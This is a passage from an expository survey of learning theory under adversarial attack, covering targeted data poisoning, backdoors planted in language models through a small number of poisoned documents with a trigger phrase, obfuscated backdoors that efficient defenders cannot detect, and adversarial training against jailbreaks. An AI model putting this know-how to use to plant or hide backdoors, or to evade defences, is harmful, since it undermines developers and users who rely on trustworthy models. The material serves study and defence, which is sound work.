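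### Attacks on a single test input

Someone who tampers with a bank's training data to get one loan approved cares about the classifier's decision on that application, not its average error. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) studies an adversary that knows the test input before it replaces a share η of the training examples. The learner does not know which input is the target. When some classifier in H is perfect on the clean data, the lowest error a learner can guarantee is of order dη.

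The factor d appears because the adversary can use its whole budget on whichever test input is drawn. Take ten points that H shatters, and give nine of them a probability of just under η each. If the test input is one of the nine, the adversary can replace every training example that contains it, and the learner has to guess. For η = 1 percent, almost 9 percent of test inputs are exposed, and the learner errs on half of those.

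Hanneke and colleagues matched this bound by having classifiers vote. In the version that is easiest to analyze, the learner splits its data into 4ηn separate blocks and trains one classifier on each. With η = 0.1 percent and 100,000 examples, that makes 400 blocks of 250. The adversary can change 100 examples, which spoils at most 100 blocks, so the vote fails only on inputs that at least 100 blocks would have got wrong without any corruption. For d = 10, the one-inclusion graph algorithm has an average error of at most 4 percent on 250 examples, so the vote fails on at most 16 percent of inputs.

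A million examples would give 4,000 blocks, but each would still contain 250 examples because the number the adversary can change grows with the sample. Larger blocks would make each voter more accurate, but the adversary could then corrupt a majority of the blocks. The vote does certify each prediction. If 320 of the 400 voters predict the same label, changing fewer than 120 examples cannot overturn the majority.

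The damage grows faster when no classifier in H is perfect. In 2025, *Agnostic Learning Under Targeted Poisoning* showed that the optimal excess error is about √(dη), up to logarithmic factors. For d = 10 and η = 0.1 percent, √(dη) is 10 percent, while dη is 1 percent. Only randomized learners achieve this, since Hanneke and colleagues had shown that an adversary can force any deterministic learner's error to at least twice the lowest error in H.

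### Extra examples with correct labels

*Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions* (Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty, 2026) studied an adversary that seems harmless. It looks at n clean examples, then adds any number of correctly labeled examples. The learner receives the shuffled mixture and must do well on the original distribution. Data curation can have the same structure, for example when someone inspects a dataset and adds more examples of a rare class.

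For one class of VC dimension 1, n added examples raise the expected error of the one-inclusion graph algorithm to 1/4. The algorithm's guarantee depends on the test input being equivalent to a randomly held-out member of the sample, and the added examples break that symmetry. A constant number of added examples is enough to raise the error of the optimal voting methods, including bagging and the majority of three, from order d/n to order (d/n) log(n/d). ERM keeps its usual guarantee of (d/n) log(n/d) however many examples the adversary adds, because uniform convergence on the clean examples still rules out every bad classifier. If the adversary must choose the added examples without seeing the clean sample, they do not harm the one-inclusion graph algorithm either.

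Larsen and colleagues left open whether some other learner could avoid the logarithm. In August, Mehrotra showed that for every d ≥ 2 there are classes on which no learner can, a result described in *When Does More Correct Data Hurt?* (Johny, 2026). In Mehrotra's construction, the adversary adds correct examples until the data look exactly the same whichever of two rules is correct, even though the rules disagree on an input of probability about (log n)/n. This cancels the gain over ERM that theorists had made since 2015.

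For many familiar classes, adding correct examples does no harm. In the blood test, the learner puts its cut-off at the smallest positive reading, and a further correct example can only move the cut-off closer to the true one. Johny calls a learner insertion-stable if correct additions can only shrink the set of inputs on which it errs, so on any given clean sample it does at least as well with the additions as without them. A learner for intervals, or for rectangles with sides parallel to the axes, is also insertion-stable if it picks the smallest one that contains all the positive examples. For every class in which the overlap of any two members' positive regions is also a member's positive region, Johny obtains an expected error below (21d + 34)/n.

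The VC dimension does not determine whether a class avoids the logarithm in its error. The class of all classifiers with at most two positive inputs has VC dimension 2 and avoids it, with an error of at most 76/n. One of Mehrotra's classes also has VC dimension 2, but its error includes the logarithm. It is not known whether halfspaces avoid it.

### Poisoned documents in language models

Developers train language models on text from the public web, where anyone can plant documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how many planted documents are needed to install a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger phrase. In their main experiment, the behavior was to produce gibberish. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and increased the amount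 of training text in proportion to model size.

At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant a backdoor and 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016 percent for the largest. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned existing models to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, and success again depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly on their share of the data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened backdoors.

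These results are compatible with theories in which damage grows with the corrupted share η. The bounds for malicious and nasty noise concern the average error on ordinary inputs, and ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so a backdoored model can easily satisfy them. The lower-bound proofs also suggest why the share is irrelevant. In those proofs, the adversary needed as many false examples of u as there were genuine ones. A trigger that never occurs in clean text has no genuine examples, however much clean text is added, so the planted documents are the model's only evidence about it. This doesn't explain why the necessary number lies between 100 and 250, which depends on how easily the model learns a rare pattern.

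The bound for targeted attacks is not reassuring either, because it is informative only if dη is well below 1. As a rough analogy, we can treat each token (a word or part of a word) as one example and the number of parameters as d. The models were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, so dη is about 21,000 at every model size.

### Detecting a planted trigger

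A defender might accept that a model has a backdoor and try to detect the trigger when it arrives. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this as a game. The attacker chooses an input distribution D and a function f from a class F. A trigger x* is then drawn at random from D, and the attacker picks a second function f* in F that differs from f at x* but on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability 1/2, and must decide which pair it received. It can read the full description of the function and draw more inputs from D.

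The trigger must be random because an attacker who could choose both functions after seeing x* could make the pair symmetric, so that the "original" looked just as suspicious as the backdoored version. The game therefore does not cover the language-model experiments, where the attacker chose the phrase. But the game lets the attacker rewrite the model in any way, whereas a poisoner controls only some of the data.

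With unlimited computing time, the defender's best probability of winning is 1 minus a term of order dε, where d is the VC dimension of F, so it approaches certainty only when ε is much smaller than 1/d. The defender uses a vote much like the one against targeted attacks. It labels about 1/(5ε) random inputs with the function it received, learns from them, and predicts the label of the suspicious input. A sample this small probably contains no input on which f and f* differ, so the prediction tends to agree with f. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and raises the alarm if most predictions contradict the received function's output on the suspicious input. For d = 10 and a backdoor that affects one input in a million, the proof gives a winning probability of about 99.98 percent.

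When ε reaches 1/d, detection can become impossible. Let D be uniform over d points that F shatters, and let f label them uniformly at random. Flipping one point's label produces another equally likely labeling, so no algorithm can tell which of the two is the original.

An efficient PAC learner can replace the slow prediction step, so every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable, provided ε is below some inverse polynomial. But under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, even when the backdoor changes the output on just one of the 2ⁿ inputs. The attacker can obfuscate the circuit so that an efficient defender cannot detect the change. The VC dimension of this class is polynomial in n, so a defender with unlimited time would almost always win.

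Defense can also be easier than learning. Consider decision trees, which ask one yes-or-no question about the input at each step until they reach a leaf with the answer. Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves, the input bits are uniformly random, and the backdoor changes the answer on at most one input in 2⁴⁰. A random input reaches a particular leaf at depth 20 or more with probability at most 2⁻²⁰, so it reaches any such leaf less than 0.1 percent of the time. The trigger reaches one leaf in the original tree f and another in the backdoored tree f*, and the trees disagree on every input that reaches the same two leaves. If the depths of these leaves add up to k, such inputs make up at least 2^(−k) of all inputs, so k must be at least 40. The leaf in f is almost always shallower than 20, and when it is, the leaf in f* must be deeper than 20. The defender therefore only has to run f*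 once on each input and flag any that ends at depth 20 or more.

This defense needs no examples, while any learner for such trees needs many. These trees may still be efficiently learnable, and Christiano and colleagues know of no natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. They suggest circuits of logarithmic depth as a candidate.

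## Attacks that are not specified in advance

The bounds for bagging assume that the learner knows U(x) for every training example and that the adversary starts from an input drawn from the training distribution. Real attacks need not satisfy either assumption. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) mentions spammers who get explicit images past a filter by laying a large colored rectangle over them. This change is easy to see, but it lies far outside the perturbation sets that researchers usually train against.

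### Learning from an attack procedure

In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021) gave the learner a perfect attack oracle instead of knowledge of U. Each call tests a classifier around one training example x, like the local equivalence queries for conjunctions, and the oracle returns a point in U(x) where the classifier is wrong, if one exists. The number of calls a learner needs depends on the Littlestone dimension, L.

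L comes from online learning, where inputs arrive one at a time and the learner predicts each label before seeing it. It is the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force on every deterministic learner while some classifier in H still fits all the labels. Equivalently, L is the depth of the deepest complete binary tree in which each node is an input, the two branches below it are its possible labels, and every path from top to bottom agrees with some classifier in H. Shattering also requires classifiers in H to produce every pattern of labels, but on points fixed in advance. The tree allows the next input to depend on the earlier labels, so L is at least the VC dimension d.

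Suppose the cut-off in the blood test lies between 0 and 100, and the adversary starts with a reading of 50. If the learner predicts 1, the adversary reveals the label 0, which puts the cut-off above 50, and continues with 75. If the learner predicts 0, the adversary reveals the label 1 and continues with 25. With real-valued readings, the adversary can keep halving the range forever, so L is infinite for thresholds, although d is 1. With N possible cut-offs, L is log₂ N, rounded down.

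The learner faces the same search when it does not know how far the adversary can change a reading. In one example, half the patients are healthy with a reading of 0, and the other half are sick with a reading of 1,024. The adversary can raise a healthy reading to any whole number up to u and lower a sick one to any whole number down to u + 1. The learner knows everything except u, and only the cut-off u + 1 is robust. If the oracle always returns the smallest change that works, each call reveals only whether u lies above or below one number. Finding u among 1,024 possibilities takes ten calls. If readings are in thousandths, it takes 20 calls, and for real numbers no fixed number of calls is enough. More patients would not help, because the learner already knows the distribution of unaltered readings.

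When L is finite, the learner can cycle through its n training examples, calling the oracle on each and updating an online learner whenever the oracle finds a mistake, until a full pass finds none. Each pass takes n calls, and an optimal online learner makes at most L mistakes, so (L + 1)n calls are enough.

The resulting classifier makes no robust errors on the training set, so this loop can replace a run of RERM. Montasser points out that the number of calls bagging needs is then L times a polynomial in d and d*, whereas the earlier bound was exponential in d and d*. Not knowing the perturbation set therefore requires extra attacks during training, but the number of examples stays at the ordinary rate.

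Practical attacks, unlike a perfect oracle, can miss a damaging change. Montasser and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for them. The learner attacks its current classifier on fresh examples, updates it after every successful attack, and stops when one classifier has survived ln((L + 1)/δ)/ε attacks in a row. For L = 10 and ε = δ = 0.05, that is 108 consecutive attacks and at most 1,188 in total. The final classifier then resists the same attack on at least 95 percent of new inputs, though a stronger attack may still succeed on all of them.

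A developer could also keep updating the classifier after release. If some classifier in H withstands every attack and the developer learns the true label after each successful attack, attackers succeed at most L times, even if they keep changing their methods.

### Arbitrary test inputs and the right to abstain

Goldwasser and colleagues dropped perturbation sets altogether. In their model, PQ learning, the training inputs come from a distribution P and the test inputs from any other distribution Q. The learner receives labeled examples from P and unlabeled inputs from Q. It outputs a classifier and a set of inputs on which to use it, and abstains on the rest. With probability at least 1 − δ, two rates must add up to at most ε:

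- the probability that an input from Q is accepted and misclassified
- the probability that an input from P is rejected.

The learner must be able to abstain, because Q may consist of inputs unlike anything in the training set. It also needs the unlabeled test inputs. Suppose H consists of intervals and all 10,000 training examples have label 0. The true interval may lie in a gap between two neighboring training inputs, and Q may be concentrated in that gap. A learner that ignores the test inputs would have to abstain in every gap, and therefore on nearly every input.

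A learner that sees 10,000 test inputs can reject only those in gaps that contain more than 100 of them and label the rest 0. The true interval lies in a single gap, so at most 100 accepted inputs, or 1 percent, get the wrong label. At most 99 gaps can contain more than 100 test inputs. Even if the adversary picks the widest gaps, they typically make up only about 5.6 percent of P. If the learner tolerates a 10 percent error rate, it rejects at most nine gaps, or about 0.7 percent of P. In general, an error rate of ε on Q corresponds to a rejection rate of d/(nε) on P, up to logarithmic factors.

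Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, extends this idea to every class of finite VC dimension. It trains a classifier h by ERM, then searches H for another classifier that agrees with h on all the training examples but disagrees with it on more than a fraction ε of the test inputs. If it finds one, it rejects every input on which the two disagree and repeats the search on the remaining inputs. Each round rejects more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, so there are at most 1/ε rounds.

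The true rule also agrees with h on the training set, so when the search finds nothing, the two can disagree on at most a fraction ε of the test inputs, counting only accepted ones. The algorithm never rejects a training input, so by a VC argument it rarely rejects a new input from P. The argument also covers an adversary that chooses the test set after seeing h.

Setting the two rates equal makes each √(d/n), up to logarithms, so PQ learning takes on the order of d/ε² labeled examples. For d = 10 and ε = 0.01, that is 100,000, compared with 1,000 for ordinary learning. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no learner can improve on this rate in the worst case, even with unlimited unlabeled test inputs.

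For example, let H contain all classifiers that give label 1 to at most ten inputs. Under P, 1,000 rare inputs have probability 1/100,000 each, and one common input makes up the other 99 percent. Q is uniform on the rare inputs, of which ten have label 1. A training set of 100,000 examples misses about 37 percent of the rare inputs. If the learner rejects the missed inputs, it rejects 0.37 percent of P. If it accepts them, its best guess is label 0, and it errs on 0.37 percent of Q. In ordinary learning, the same guess would err on only 0.0037 percent of P, because the rare inputs make up just 1 percent of P.

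PQ learning counts errors against the true label of the input as received, as the exact-in-the-ball definition does. No distribution-free guarantee was possible under that definition, but a PQ learner can abstain where the data do not determine the label.

The drawback of this protection is that nothing limits how often the learner abstains on Q. If Q and P do not overlap, it may reject every test input, so an attacker who cannot cause errors may still be able to make the system useless. Noise is also more harmful than usual. If the best classifier errs on a share η of both distributions, the combined rate of errors and rejections can be forced up to the order of √η, or about 10 percent when η is 1 percent.

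### Rejecting the whole test set

Rejectron relies on ERM, which is intractable for many classes. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, found efficient algorithms for a coarser task, where the learner accepts or rejects the test set as a whole. If it accepts, its classifier must have error at most ε on the test distribution. The learner must accept if the test inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs.

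One method compares the training and test inputs by their moments, which are the average values of products of a few coordinates. If the moments match, the learner fits a polynomial to the training data and uses its sign as the classifier. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average is about the same on both distributions. A good fit on the training inputs therefore remains good on the test inputs.

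These algorithms need a well-behaved training distribution, such as a Gaussian, and even that is not always enough. For example, a function on bits is monotone if changing a 0 to a 1 never turns a positive label negative. On k uniformly random bits, learning monotone functions takes roughly 2^√k time in the ordinary setting, but certifying the learner's accuracy on an unknown test distribution takes time exponential in k.

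Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, proved that rejecting a whole test set and judging each input are computationally equivalent tasks when the guarantee must hold for every training distribution, even though the first seems much easier. Suppose the coarse learner, which accepts or rejects whole test sets, rejects a set of m test inputs. If we replace these inputs one at a time with fresh training inputs, the learner must accept at the end, so at least one replacement raises its probability of accepting by at least about 1/m. This gives a way to guess, slightly better than chance, whether a single input came from the training or the test distribution.

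The proof combines many such weak guesses to divide the input space into regions. The new learner uses the coarse learner's classifier where the coarse learner accepts, and abstains where nearly all inputs come from the test distribution. In the remaining regions, test inputs are so rare that the new learner can assign any label.

Because of the equivalence, computational hardness for one kind of learner also applies to the other. An efficient learner of either kind for halfspaces, with no assumption about the training distribution, would solve a long-standing open problem in ordinary PAC learning. The obstacle is computational, since halfspaces have finite VC dimension and the data are again sufficient. It disappears if the learner can ask for the true labels of inputs of its choice before it sees the test set.

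### Inputs that arrive one at a time

A deployed system usually has to make predictions before it has seen the whole test set. In *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) studied a stream of T inputs, each either a clean draw from a fixed distribution or chosen by an adversary. The learner predicts or abstains and then sees the true label, but never finds out which inputs were clean. Every mistake counts as an error, but an abstention counts only if the input was clean.

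Without abstention, the adversary could force a mistake in every round of the blood test by halving the range of possible cut-offs. A learner that can abstain and knows the clean distribution can use these mistakes to limit later ones. It tracks the gap between the highest reading known to be healthy and the lowest known to be sick. For a reading inside the gap, it predicts the label that, if correct, would leave the more probable part of the gap, so every mistake at least halves the gap's probability. After 20 mistakes that probability is below one in a million, and the learner starts to abstain inside the gap. Over a million rounds, it then abstains on less than one clean reading on average.

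For general classes, Goel and colleagues bounded the total error by the order of d² log T. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, improved this to at most

d · ln(1 + T)/ln(4/3)

mistakes and two expected clean abstentions. For d = 10 and a million rounds, that is 480 mistakes.

A learner that does not know the clean distribution cannot measure the gap, because past readings may be fake. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) proves that the total error must then grow with √T for some class of VC dimension 1. In a version of the proof with 10,000 rounds, the stream consists of 100 blocks, each with 100 new inputs that come up at random. Exactly one input in each block has label 1, and the learner cannot know which until it appears. One block, chosen at random,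 is clean.

A learner that predicts 0 until the positive input appears makes one mistake in each of about 63 blocks. Abstaining does not help, because an abstention counts against the learner with probability 1/100, the same as the probability that predicting 0 would have been wrong.

Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, showed that finite VC dimension is still enough for the error per round to approach zero if the adversary fixes its inputs in advance. Blanchard and colleagues found that the best rate in this setting is √(dT) for both mistakes and abstentions on clean inputs, where d is the VC dimension and T is the number of rounds. For d = 10 and a million rounds, that is about 3,200, ignoring constants. Their bounds against adversaries that react to the learner require the class to have more structure, as linear classifiers do.

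### Adversarial training of language models

Language models have no agreed perturbation set. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse, and an attacker can phrase the same request in countless ways. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch et al., 2026) explains that robustness for language models therefore means avoiding harmful output whatever the prompt, rather than keeping the same label when the input changes slightly. A model that refuses everything meets this standard, so training must also preserve useful answers to harmless requests.

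Narrow attacks are easier to study. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) used automated searches to append a short string to an input and measured how often this changed a correct answer. They tested models with 8 million to 14 billion parameters, mostly on classification tasks such as spotting spam.

Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to fool. On movie reviews, one attack nearly always succeeded against the smallest model and less than 20 percent of the time against a model with 12 billion parameters. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which measures attacks by the computation they use, also found that how much a larger model helps depends on the type of attack.

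During adversarial training, larger models needed fewer examples but more computation to reach a given level of robustness. VC bounds would suggest that larger models need more examples, since they can fit more labelings. The bounds do not include the effect of what a model has already learned from its original training text, which probably helps larger models more.

Howe and colleagues also found that when attacker and defender both doubled their computation, attacks succeeded more often at every model size studied. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew. They suggest it could eventually reverse, but they are extrapolating from models that are small by 2026 standards.

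Robustness to one attack only partly transfers to others. Howe and colleagues found that larger models' robustness often transferred better to a new kind of attack. But Hu and colleagues describe adversarially trained models that resist optimized strings and still comply when someone rewords or translates the request. They attribute this to training prompts that cover too little of natural language, and cite Schmidt and colleagues on how much data robust learning requires. The Gaussian lower bound is a weak explanation for this failure, because it concerns a shortage of examples from the right distribution. If a curated set of harmful requests omits whole ways of phrasing them, adding more examples of the same kind will not help.

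Their remedy does address coverage. They used a diffusion language model to generate prompts that might elicit given harmful responses, and kept 1,600 of these prompts for adversarial training. They report considerably better robustness to several kinds of attack than earlier methods achieved. The language model had already been trained on other text, so it added outside information, unlike the image generators trained only on CIFAR-10.

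Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, give more weight to the adversarial examples on which a model performs worst. This guards against a change in the mix of known attacks, but it cannot add a kind of prompt that the training set lacks.

### Which guarantees apply to prompts

The distribution-free theorems for known perturbation sets do not cover jailbreaks. Nobody can list the perturbation set U(x) for a prompt, no attack procedure is guaranteed to find every harmful rewording, and attackers do not draw their requests from the training distribution. The correct label can also be uncertain. In their tests of generated text, Howe and colleagues and Hu and colleagues used another language model to judge whether a response was harmful.

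The result for imperfect attacks is closer to current practice. It guarantees robustness only against the attack used in training, which is consistent with the failures on reworded requests. But its bounds are uninformative for large networks, because L is at least as large as the VC dimension, which is already too large to be useful. For the same reason, the limit of L successful attacks on a continually updated model is too high to be reassuring.

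Language models can already abstain by refusing, and PQ learning gives a reason to base refusals on incoming prompts as well as on the training set. A developer who sees many similar, unfamiliar requests can treat the cluster as suspicious even if each request looks harmless alone. But Rejectron would not work with a class of networks that can fit any labels. Some network in the class would agree with h on the training set and disagree with it on every new prompt, so Rejectron would reject every new prompt.

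A smaller class avoids this. For a linear classifier that uses 1,000 features computed by the language model, d/ε² is about 10 million labeled prompts at ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms. This figure also assumes that some linear classifier on those features labels every prompt correctly, including prompts attackers have not yet written.
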